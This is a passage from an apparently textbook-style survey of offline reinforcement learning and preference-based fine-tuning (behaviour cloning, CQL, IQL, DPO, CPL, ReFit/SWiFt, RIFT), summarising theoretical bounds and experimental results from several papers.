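The result depends on how the learner estimates Q. Averaging the totals of the recorded drives would give both first roads a value of 1, because couriers who start well finish badly. Temporal-difference learning adds the immediate reward to an estimated value of the next situation. If that estimate averages over everyone who crossed the bridge, each first road gets the right credit. SARSA, a simple form of temporal-difference learning, uses the value of the next recorded action. Here that action always comes from the same courier, so SARSA would also value both first roads equally.

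### When offline reinforcement learning beats imitation

Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) learns a policy from a fixed dataset using recorded rewards, usually through a value function. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares offline RL with imitation, including cases where the imitator has expert data. Its main algorithm is conservative, meaning that it subtracts a penalty from each action's reward, with larger penalties for actions that have few records.

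The analysis measures the gap to the optimal policy and makes two assumptions. The first is that a coverage coefficient C\* is finite. C\* is the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy takes an action in a situation and how often that combination appears in the data. It is 1 for data from the optimal policy, and 2 both in the running example and for the couriers. The second assumption is that no episode earns more than 1 in total, as in a task that a robot either completes or fails. Without constants and logarithms, the bounds on the gap are

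behaviour cloning: (C\* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N

offline RL: √( C\*|S|H/N ) + C\*|S|H/N,

where N now counts recorded steps.

When C\* is 1, no offline method can guarantee a gap below order |S|H/N in every problem, and cloning already achieves that order. When C\* is larger, the first term of cloning's bound doesn't shrink with more data, while the whole bound for offline RL does. That first term is very loose, since with H = 100 it exceeds the largest possible return once C\* passes 1.02. But cloning does fall short of the expert, because SFT converges to the data policy. C\* can exceed 1 even with a perfect expert, for example if the robot starts from different positions in use than in the recordings.

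#### Situations where the choice matters

A robot arm can approach an object along many paths, but it has to close its gripper correctly. Kumar and colleagues call a situation non-critical if many actions there are nearly as good as the best one, each losing at most ε/H. Offline RL can use rewards to learn any of these actions, while cloning tries to reproduce the demonstrator's exact choices.

The analysis considers tasks where every policy spends at most 1/H of its time in critical situations, or about one step per episode. The formal result shows only that offline RL's gap is at most of the same order as cloning's. It also requires every action to appear a minimum number of times in every situation, which pure expert data rarely provide.

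#### Noisy data

Data from an expert who sometimes errs can show which actions cause failure and how to recover. Suppose that, for some number b, every combination of situation and action with a frequency of at least b/H under the optimal policy has a frequency of at least b in the data. The gap for offline RL is then at most of order

√( H/(bN) ) + H/(bN) + √b + C\*|S|/N.

Kumar and colleagues set b to √H/N and conclude that the gap grows as √H, compared with H for cloning expert data. But a bound of √H is uninformative when no return can exceed 1. Setting b to √(H/N) gives a more useful bound, with leading terms of order (H/N)^(1/4), but makes the coverage condition hard to meet. Frequencies sum to 1, so at most 1/b combinations can reach frequency b. With H = 100 and a million recorded steps, that is at most 100 combinations.

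Kumar and colleagues tested these ideas with conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline RL method that keeps its value estimates low for actions the data do not support. The table gives success rates in percent on three simulated robot tasks with equal amounts of data. The noisy data contained failed attempts by a scripted expert with added noise.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data, untuned | CQL, expert data, tuned | CQL, noisy data |
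|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

Most of the improvement came from the noisy data, since CQL did far worse with expert data alone. Tuning also mattered, and Kumar and colleagues did it without new trials on the robot. On human demonstrations of hand movements, tuned CQL did better than cloning at hammering (78.1% to 71.0%) but worse at opening a door (79.1% to 86.3%).

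A single round of advantage weighting may not be enough when demonstrators rarely take the good actions. Suppose they take a safe road worth 0.3 half the time and a road to a junction the other half. At the junction, one exit earns 1 and the other 0, and they take the good exit only 10% of the time. The junction is worth 0.1 on average, so the safe road looks better. At β = 0.1, one round of weighting raises the return from 0.2 to 0.38. The new policy nearly always takes the good exit, so recalculating the values makes the junction worth almost 1, and a second round raises the return to 0.995. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under their coverage condition, repeated rounds can have a large advantage on long tasks when the demonstrators are poor.

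#### What later work found

These experiments date from 2022, and later results have been less favourable to offline RL. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) note that offline RL often does worse than imitation in practice. They found that how a method turns values into a policy often matters more than how it learns the values.

AWR selectively copies recorded actions. DDPG+BC instead trains the policy to choose actions with high estimated values, and adds an SFT term to keep the policy near the data. It did at least as well as AWR in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value-learning method. On one simulated running task, it scored 131, compared with 78 for AWR.

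Park and colleagues also found that policies often performed well in recorded situations and failed in new ones. Lower-quality data that covered more situations helped, which agrees with the earlier results on noisy data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still recommends behaviour cloning as the first baseline for any offline RL study. If a more complex method cannot beat that baseline, the data may contain too little information or the value estimates may be overfitted.

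### Errors in the value estimate

Unlike plain SFT, offline RL needs rewards, a record of which situation followed each action, and usually a value model. Errors in the value model change the policy. For example, at β = 0.2, overestimating an advantage by 0.5 multiplies the step's weight by about 12.

Choosing the action with the highest estimated value makes this worse, because it favours overestimates. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate then averages 0.15. Temporal-difference learning carries this excess back to the previous situation, where the next choice adds more. Over 100 steps, the total could reach 15. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) identifies accumulating errors as a major reason many standard methods stop improving with more data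 on long tasks. Shortening the effective horizon restored much of the improvement.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids estimating the values of unrecorded actions. It fits V(s) with a squared error that has weight τ when V is too low and 1 − τ when it is too high. At the couriers' bridge, where half the recorded actions are worth 1 and half are worth 0, this gives V = τ. Setting τ = 0.9 therefore values the bridge at 0.9, close to the value of its best recorded road. IQL still depends on accurate value estimates for the recorded actions.

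### Preferences over whole trajectories

Total scores and preferences can reveal the quality of individual steps if the trajectories combine those steps in enough ways. If each courier chose a road independently on each leg, some drives would earn 2 points, some 1 and some 0. Comparing drives that differ only in the first road would then show how many points that road adds.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies how much is lost by having only totals (outcome supervision) instead of a reward for every step (process supervision). Its method fits step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals. It would need a great deal of data if that data had to cover every useful trajectory. Couriers who choose at random between two roads on each of ten legs would take the best route once in 1,024 drives on average. But they would take the fast road on any particular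 leg half the time, so the coverage coefficient for single steps is only 2.

Jia and colleagues prove that step coverage is enough, up to factors that grow polynomially with the horizon. Their bound for DPO on n pairs is of order

H^(3/2) V_max e^(2V_max) √( C_sa log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

The result bounds how far DPO falls short of the ideal policy, measured by return minus the KL penalty. C_sa is the largest step coverage coefficient over all policies in Π, and V_max bounds both the total reward and the size of the implicit rewards. The result assumes realisability, preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and a deterministic environment. As in the earlier bounds for DPO, the number of preference pairs needed grows exponentially with V_max.

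This bound helps little with language models, because the situation at each token includes all the text so far, so covering the final step means covering the whole answer. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and expect more benefit in settings such as robotics, where different trajectories can pass through the same situation.

The proof also assumes that one memoryless policy produced all the trajectories, so it does not apply to the original couriers, who belong to two groups with consistent habits. All their drives earn 1 point, and a reward of 0.5 for every road fits these totals perfectly. DPO does not help either, because the judges choose between the two kinds of drive at random. The loss determines only the difference between the changes on the two legs, so it does not push training that starts at the data policy away from it.

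#### Advantages as step rewards

A developer who can run new attempts from intermediate steps can use the results to estimate step rewards. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy can serve as these rewards, because maximising their sum gives the same optimal policy as the original reward. Q-values can fail as step rewards because summing them counts later rewards more than once. Suppose one action earns 0.6 immediately and another leads to a certain 0.4 at the next step. The first action is better, but the Q-values along the second path are 0.4 at both steps and add up to 0.8.

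Errors in the advantages can lead to a large loss. If their mean squared error is ε, the loss is guaranteed to be at most 2H√(Cε) plus any error in the search for the best policy, where C measures coverage. With H = 100, C = 2 and no search error, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires a root-mean-square error below about 0.00035.

### Preferences based on regret

A judge who compares two unfinished attempts may consider where each is heading. If a robot earns a reward only at its goal, two clips that end before it gets there both earn zero, even if one shows it moving towards the goal and the other away from it. A Bradley-Terry model based on the reward within each clip therefore predicts that the judge will choose between them at random.

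Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, assume instead that judges prefer the clip with less regret, which is the value lost by not acting optimally. The negative of a clip's regret is the sum of its actions' advantages under the optimal policy. For the policy that maximises reward plus α times its own randomness, measured by entropy, these advantages satisfy

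A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s).

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss for contrastive preference learning (CPL):

L_CPL(π) = −(1/N) Σ log σ( α Σ γ^t log π(a_t⁺ | s_t⁺) − α Σ γ^t log π(a_t⁻ | s_t⁻) ).

The inner sums run over the steps of the preferred and rejected clips, and γ discounts later steps. CPL needs neither a reward model nor a value function. It recovers the optimal policy when given unlimited comparisons that follow the regret model. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case of CPL where each clip contains one action and both clips start from the same situation.

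The CPL loss still adds up all the steps in a clip. The two kinds of courier drive have equal regret, so the policy would again learn nothing from comparing whole drives. Comparing clips of a single leg would solve this. When data is limited, CPL, like DPO, can also favour unrecorded actions. Hejna and colleagues reduce this risk by multiplying the rejected clip's sum by a number below 1, which favours policies that keep the recorded actions likely.

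*Contrastive Preference Learning* tests CPL on six simulated robot tasks, comparing 64-step clips from 2,500 episodes by policies that succeeded about half the time. With comparisons between all 2,500 clips, success rates averaged 67% for CPL, 56% for a method that first learned a reward and then applied IQL, and 51% for SFT on the preferred clips. Cloning the best 10% of whole episodes, chosen by their true reward, averaged 48%. With camera images and only one comparison for every two clips, CPL's lead over the IQL method almost disappeared (65.4% to 64.9%).

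The labels in these tests came from regret estimates by a fully trained agent, so they followed CPL's assumption by design. Results with 100 or 500 real human preferences were mixed. On one hopping task, CPL scored 109 and the IQL method scored 89. On one walking task, CPL scored 48 and IQL scored 72.

#### Accounting for who acted

CPL treats the recorded steps as though the optimal policy had produced them. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) notes that this can confuse a demonstrator's poor choices with bad luck in the environment. If a good step comes just before someone else's mistake, training may penalize the good step. The paper proposes labeling each trajectory with the policy that produced it and adjusting for how far that policy later departs from the optimal one.

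*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to language models as RePO. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 60.1% on Arena-Hard when trained with RePO and 44.5% with DPO. But it scored 63.9% with KTO, which learns from separate judgements of good and bad answers and does not use the policy that wrote them. RePO's improvement over DPO is therefore weak evidence that accounting for the policy that wrote each step helped.

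### Learning step values from retries

Human demonstrations sometimes include corrections, which suggest that something went wrong just before them. For example, an operator may miss an object, back away and try again. The ReTVL method, introduced in *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026), uses these moments to train a value model for robots.

An annotator marks the point where each correction starts. Away from these points, the value model learns to predict progress through the task, from 0 at the start of a successful demonstration to 1 at its end. Around a correction, it learns from pairs of moments to assign a lower value near the marked point than shortly before or after it. A Bradley-Terry loss on these pairs gives less weight to those that reach further from the marked point.

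The method then splits each demonstration into short chunks of actions and measures how much the estimated value changes over each one. If this change is r, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes in the dataset, the chunk's weight is approximately

(r − μ + 2σ) / (4σ), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

An average chunk has a weight of 0.5, and a chunk two standard deviations worse than average has a weight of zero. Weighted behaviour cloning can therefore reduce the influence of the missed grasp and still learn from the recovery.

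Qin and colleagues trained the value model on 30 annotated demonstrations per task. They used it to weight a separate set of 200 demonstrations, or 80 for the simplest task. They tested each policy in 20 trials on a real robot arm. RECAP is a similar weighting method whose values come only from progress. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Plain cloning | RECAP weights | ReTVL weights |
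|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a spoon | 60 | 65 | 85 |
| Stack blocks | 45 | 80 | 95 |
| Fold a towel | 50 | 65 | 80 |
| Open a drawer | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| Average | 41 | 63 | 80 |

ReTVL did best on all four tasks, though twenty trials are too few to measure the difference on any one task precisely. As intended, it also gave little weight to chunks that annotators had marked as bad. Their average weight was 0.11, compared with 0.54 under RECAP and 1 under plain cloning.

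When Qin and colleagues replaced the comparisons between moments with progress targets that dropped by hand-set amounts around each correction, the model gave the moments before a mistake a higher value than the correction point in only 49% of cases, down from 74%. ReTVL needs operators who notice their mistakes and annotators who can see when a correction begins. If nobody corrects an error, there is no retry to mark, and a failed correction violates the assumption that the value recovers afterwards.

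## Experiments comparing SFT, quality weighting and DPO

Few experiments compare SFT, quality weighting and DPO using the same starting model and data. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper that introduced ReFit and SWiFt, comes closest. Most other studies change the data or the starting model along with the objective, which makes it harder to tell what caused differences in results.

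### The same conversations with different objectives

Mukherjee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six benchmarks: ARC, OpenBookQA and SciQA (science), MMLU (general knowledge), CoSQL (database queries) and MathDial (mathematics). For each of 500 questions per benchmark, the model held a three-step conversation with a scripted teacher, which asked for a solution, then more thought, then a final answer. The researchers repeated each conversation three times at different temperatures, and GPT-4o scored the results out of 10. In "thinking" mode, the model also had to put its reasoning between special tags.

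ReFit weights each conversation by its mark, and SWiFt standardises the three marks for each question before weighting. The filtered SFT baseline, STaR-GATE, imitates only the highest-marked conversations. The DPO baseline uses the best and worst final answers to a question as a preference pair. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark and mode | Untrained | Filtered SFT | ReFit | SWiFt | DPO |
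|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, thinking | 37.7 | 69.9 | 78.9 | 79.9 | 64.7 |
| MMLU, thinking | 27.7 | 60.0 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 63.9 |
| OpenBookQA, thinking | 36.3 | 65.5 | 65.0 | 68.1 | 61.9 |
| SciQA, thinking | 49.6 | 81.9 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 79.2 |
| CoSQL, thinking | 20.0 | 61.7 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 51.7 |
| MathDial, thinking | 0 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 19.3 | 14.7 |
| ARC, standard | 56.5 | 79.7 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 63.8 |
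| MMLU, standard | 30.1 | 68.4 | 69.2 | 72.2 | 54.9 |
| OpenBookQA, standard | 43.3 | 75.1 | 75.6 | 76.6 | 50.2 |
| SciQA, standard | 65.2 | 90.0 | 94.5 | 95.0 | 76.1 |
| CoSQL, standard | 12.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 65.8 | 28.3 |
| MathDial, standard | 0 | 10.7 | 6.0 | 9.7 | 21.0 |
| Average | 31.6 | 60.7 | 63.8 | 66.0 | 52.5 |

SWiFt has the highest average, but other methods beat it on some tests. Filtered SFT leads by 2 points on ARC in standard mode, which is less than the standard error of either score. DPO's accuracy on MathDial in standard mode is more than twice SWiFt's, a lead much too large to be chance.

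Weighting outperforms filtering in thinking mode, where ReFit averages 63.4% and filtered SFT 57.3%, but in standard mode they are almost equal, at 64.2% and 64.1%. The two methods have nearly the same loss, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of the weights, although ReFit also trains on the conversations that the filter discards.

#### Accuracy and the training reward

Weighting has almost no advantage over filtering on GPT-4o's overall mark, which all the methods used as their reward. Averaged over the 12 tests, the marks are 5.78 for SWiFt, 5.75 for ReFit, 5.70 for filtered SFT, 5.57 for the untrained model and 4.62 for DPO. DPO scored below the untrained model even though its preference labels came from the same marks.

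Formatting probably explains much of the untrained model's low accuracy. On MMLU in thinking mode, it scored 27.7%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But when GPT-4o separately graded whether answers were correct, the untrained model averaged 6.57 and SWiFt 6.42. The teacher required the final answer in a fixed form outside the thinking tags. A model that reached the right answer but didn't put it in this form could lose credit, so some of the large gains from training may come from learning the format.

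#### Whether the comparison is fair to DPO

The plain DPO baseline answers the question without the conversation, so it cannot revise its first attempt. A second baseline, StepDPO, compares alternative replies at each step of the conversation. StepDPO's accuracy is within three points of plain DPO's on every test, so the missing conversation alone is unlikely to explain plain DPO's low scores.

Both DPO models also usually left out the thinking tags they were instructed to use. On ARC, MMLU, OpenBookQA and SciQA, the untrained model produced the tags in 54% to 75% of cases. DPO training reduced this to under 12%, while SWiFt raised it to over 96%. But the missing tags cannot explain the results in standard mode, where the models were not instructed to use them and DPO was even further behind SWiFt (17 points on average, compared with 10 in thinking mode). A distilled version of filtered SFT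 also left out most of the tags, yet it had the highest accuracy of any method on OpenBookQA in thinking mode (69.0%).

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that weighting does better than DPO because DPO loses information when it reduces marks to a choice between two answers. SWiFt loses much of the same information because it standardises the marks. It gives marks of 8, 7 and 7 the same weights as marks of 8, 1 and 1 (1.15, −0.58 and −0.58). ReFit distinguishes these cases, but it was less accurate than SWiFt on average.

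DPO may also have done worse because it had too few comparisons. Even if every question supplied a pair, DPO would have at most 500 per benchmark, and many of those pairs would differ only slightly in their marks, which are noisy. The researchers were also testing their own methods against baselines they had implemented themselves. The experiment is good evidence that weighting works well on a few hundred questions, but it doesn't establish that DPO would do worse with more pairs and careful tuning.

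In another test, the model could ask the teacher clarifying questions. ReFit answered 28% of OpenBookQA questions correctly, SWiFt 24%, StepDPO 20% and plain DPO 10%. On SciQA, SWiFt scored 26%, ReFit 24%, and StepDPO and plain DPO 8% each. The standard errors are mostly between 4 and 6 points, so only the larger differences are informative. GPT-4o gave the untrained model the highest overall mark on both benchmarks, although that model was the least accurate or tied for least accurate.

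### Learning from poor answers without DPO

SWiFt may do better than ReFit because its negative weights also teach the model what to avoid, but those weights let its objective grow without limit.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, propose a loss without this problem. It keeps the logarithm for answers with positive rewards and uses the probability itself for those with negative rewards:

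L_RIFT(π) = −Σ₊ r(x, y) log π(y | x) − Σ₋ r(x, y) π(y | x),

where the first sum covers the good answers and the second the bad ones. Lowering a bad answer's probability from 1% to zero now changes its term by only 1% of its reward. With SWiFt's standardised weights, the running example has no best policy under the SWiFt objective, but under this loss the best policy always gives the good answer.

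The gradient of the second term is proportional to π, which is tiny for a long answer, so the term would have little effect on whole answers unless the developer used token probabilities or adjusted for length. The same is true of DFT.

*RIFT* compares its method with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which runs SFT on only the model's successful answers. RIFT consistently did better on mathematics benchmarks with several base models. Both methods train on answers the model generated itself, but RIFT also uses the failures. The result supports training on poor answers, which RIFT does without preference pairs.

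### Adding DPO to a fine-tuned model

DPO usually follows SFT, so a developer may care more about what DPO adds after SFT than about which is better alone. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this for a research agent, a language model that answers difficult questions by searching the web and reading pages over many steps.

Qwen3-8B was first fine-tuned on 33,000 trajectories from stronger models. A filter had removed trajectories with tool errors, wrong answers or poor reasoning, so this stage was a form of quality-weighted SFT. The fine-tuned model then made several attempts at each task, and another language model scored them. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst, and dropping ties, gave about 21,000 preference pairs for DPO. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on the first attempt.

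| Benchmark | After SFT | After SFT and DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 3.9 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 2.4 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 2.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 2.1 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 1.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 1.7 |

DPO improved every score, by 2.2 points on average. The SFT model is a suitable baseline for the second stage as a whole, but that stage added new attempts and new scores as well as the DPO objective, so the gain may come mostly from the extra data. Running SFT again on the highest-scoring attempts would have shown how much of the gain required DPO.

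Zhou and colleagues argue that agents of this kind can do without online reinforcement learning. In their own trial, 50 steps of online training cost about $350 in web searches. But results from other developers in the same comparison suggest that it can improve scores much more than DPO did here. On the Chinese BrowseComp test, it raised the score of WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, from 28.3% to 44.1%, though it slightly lowered the score of DeepDive, a 9-billion-parameter agent, from 15.7% to 15.1%. Because the agents differ in size and training data, we can't tell from these figures which approach is better.

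#### DPO without the SFT stage

Skipping SFT usually gives a worse result than using both stages. In *When Inverse Data Outperforms*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with forward and reverse reasoning. They had a language model reverse 1,000 questions with worked solutions, so that each original answer became part of a new question. A forward question might ask for a gas molecule's energy at a given temperature, and its reverse would ask for the temperature at a given energy.

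The two halves of this dataset differ in direction but were not designed to differ in quality. In each preference pair, the preferred answer is the correct solution to the question, and the rejected answer is the solution to the reversed question. DPO therefore learns which answer belongs to which question, but not which of two attempts at the same question is better. The table shows average accuracy in percent on two mathematics tests and one science test.

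| Training | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, forward questions only | 42.6 | 50.6 |
| SFT, reverse questions only | 46.6 | 57.4 |
| SFT, both | 31.5 | 53.6 |
| DPO on both, without SFT | 34.5 | 44.1 |
| SFT on both, then DPO | 38.6 | 55.9 |

Training with both stages beat DPO alone by 4 points for the smaller model and 12 for the larger one. DPO alone did better than SFT on the mixture for the smaller model but much worse for the larger one. For both models, SFT on the reverse questions beat every method that used DPO, so the choice of data mattered more than the choice of objective.

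DPO also helped only where mixing the data had hurt performance. When Deng and colleagues applied it to 7B models trained on a single direction, accuracy fell from 42.6% to 40.3% for forward questions and from 46.6% to 43.8% for reverse ones. The 14B model's average improvement is also less reliable than it looks, because all of it comes from AIME, where a 10-point rise means three more correct answers out of 30. Its scores on the other two tests fell slightly.

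Differences in training make the effect of skipping SFT hard to interpret. SFT ran for 10 passes through the data, while DPO ran for at most 200 steps at a much lower learning rate. DPO alone may have had too little training to teach a new way of reasoning. Deng and colleagues also give no scores for the untrained models, so it isn't clear whether DPO alone improved them.

A smaller study, *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025), has similar problems. Pant trained OPT-350M, a small language model, on HH-RLHF and measured the share of its answers that a reward model classed as acceptable. The original model scored 32%, DPO 41%, SFT 52% and SFT followed by DPO 55%. SFT made two passes through the data, while DPO made one and trained only a small set of added parameters. The test used 100 prompts, so the combined method's lead over SFT is three answers.

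An initial SFT stage is most clearly needed when a task requires a strict format, as in the Agentic-DPO experiment, where a model without that stage scored zero. SFT directly raises the probability of usable answers, while DPO only compares answers. In the user-edit experiment by Misra and colleagues, the combined loss did far better on summaries than either loss alone, which suggests that SFT can also help during preference training.

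### Changing the source of the preferred answers

A speech experiment shows the data's effect more clearly because it changes the expert while keeping the model and objective fixed. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained two text-to-speech systems, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS, on pairs of spoken versions of the same text. The preferred version was expert speech, either a human recording or the output of a stronger system, Qwen3-TTS. The rejected version was the trained system's own speech.

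They compared DPO with three related losses. WPO gives more weight to pairs that the current model is likely to produce. APO-zero and NCA score the preferred and rejected answers separately, as GSIL does for text. The table shows word error rates in percent on the LibriTTS test set, at β = 0.1. The error rate measures how often a speech recogniser's transcript differs from the intended words, so lower is better.

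| | CosyVoice, recordings | CosyVoice, synthetic | GPT-SoVITS, recordings | GPT-SoVITS, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained on pairs | 3.87 | 3.87 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| DPO | 4.59 | 3.27 | 18.12 | 7.54 |
| WPO | 4.81 | 3.22 | 13.03 | 7.59 |
| APO-zero | 3.73 | 3.32 | 11.78 | 6.73 |
| NCA | 3.76 | 3.62 | 9.71 | 7.20 |

DPO made both systems less intelligible with human recordings but more intelligible with synthetic speech. The choice of objective mattered more with the recordings (GPT-SoVITS error rates ranged from 9.71% to 18.12%) than with synthetic speech (6.73% to 7.59%).

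One reason is that the systems must convert speech into their own tokens before learning from it, and this conversion damages the speech. After conversion for CosyVoice, the recordings lost most of their advantage in intelligibility over the system's own output, while the synthetic speech kept nearly all of its advantage. Quality after conversion therefore matters more than the quality of the expert's original recording, and a label could name the recording as the better answer even when the version used in training was hardly better.

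Tuning β had an even larger effect than the choice of expert. When Vu and colleagues lowered β from 0.1 to 0.01 for CosyVoice with human recordings, DPO's error rate rose from 4.59% to 29.78%, while NCA's fell slightly, from 3.76% to 3.67%. A comparison at β = 0.01 alone would have made DPO look far worse than NCA, although the same β may not produce equally strong updates under different losses.

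The experiment also weakens the common explanation that DPO fails because it lowers the probability of preferred answers. DPO reduced the probability of the expert speech by similar amounts in both CosyVoice experiments, but intelligibility improved when the expert speech was synthetic and declined when it was recorded. In some other runs, the expert speech became more likely while the model's own speech got worse. Developers therefore can't conclude that training has gone wrong just because the probability of preferred answers falls.

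Vu and colleagues also tried starting with easier targets. In the first phase, each preferred answer began with expert speech and continued with the system's own. In the second, the preferred answers were entirely expert speech, and the rejected ones came from the partly trained system. For CosyVoice with synthetic experts, DPO's error rate rose by about 1 percentage point between the phases (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.50). Rejecting the improved system's output may have undone some of what it had just learned, a problem that SPIN can also have as its model improves. But the second phase also changed the preferred answers, so the cause is unclear.

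Most of these results are single estimates, and some gains did not carry over to a second test set. For GPT-SoVITS with synthetic experts, the error rate on that set rose from 4.27% before training to 4.46% after DPO. The study also has no SFT baseline, so it cannot show whether imitating the synthetic speech would have worked as well.

### Stored pairs and fresh answers

Online DPO generates and compares new answers as the model changes, so the comparisons use answers the current model might produce. In *Ministral 3*, Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) used it to train Mistral's language models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They report that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than SFT or offline DPO, but they give no scores for offline DPO, so the size of the advantage over it is unknown.

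For each prompt, the current model wrote two answers, and a reward model estimated the probability that each was better. The loss weighted both possible outcomes by these probabilities instead of picking a single winner. If the probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model, this loss has the same ideal solution as training on many labels drawn at random from them. Any answer that fell into an endless loop automatically lost. The team also let the model use tools while generating answers and changed how β scales the loss.

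Training on newly generated answers probably helped reduce endless repetition. The models that Misra and colleagues trained with offline DPO often repeated text until they reached the length limit. A stored dataset may contain no examples of a fault that appears only during training, but online training can sample an answer with that fault and reject it before the fault gets worse. The Ultra-DPO experiment also suggests that stored data can miss such faults, since DPO's accuracy on stored pairs kept improving after the quality of the model's own answers had begun to fall.

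The softer labels and other changes could also have helped offline DPO, so *Ministral 3* does not show how much of the improvement came from fresh answers. When the team applied online DPO after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, the 8B and 14B models improved substantially on public chat benchmarks. The 3B model did not improve significantly on those benchmarks, but it did better in Mistral's internal human evaluations.
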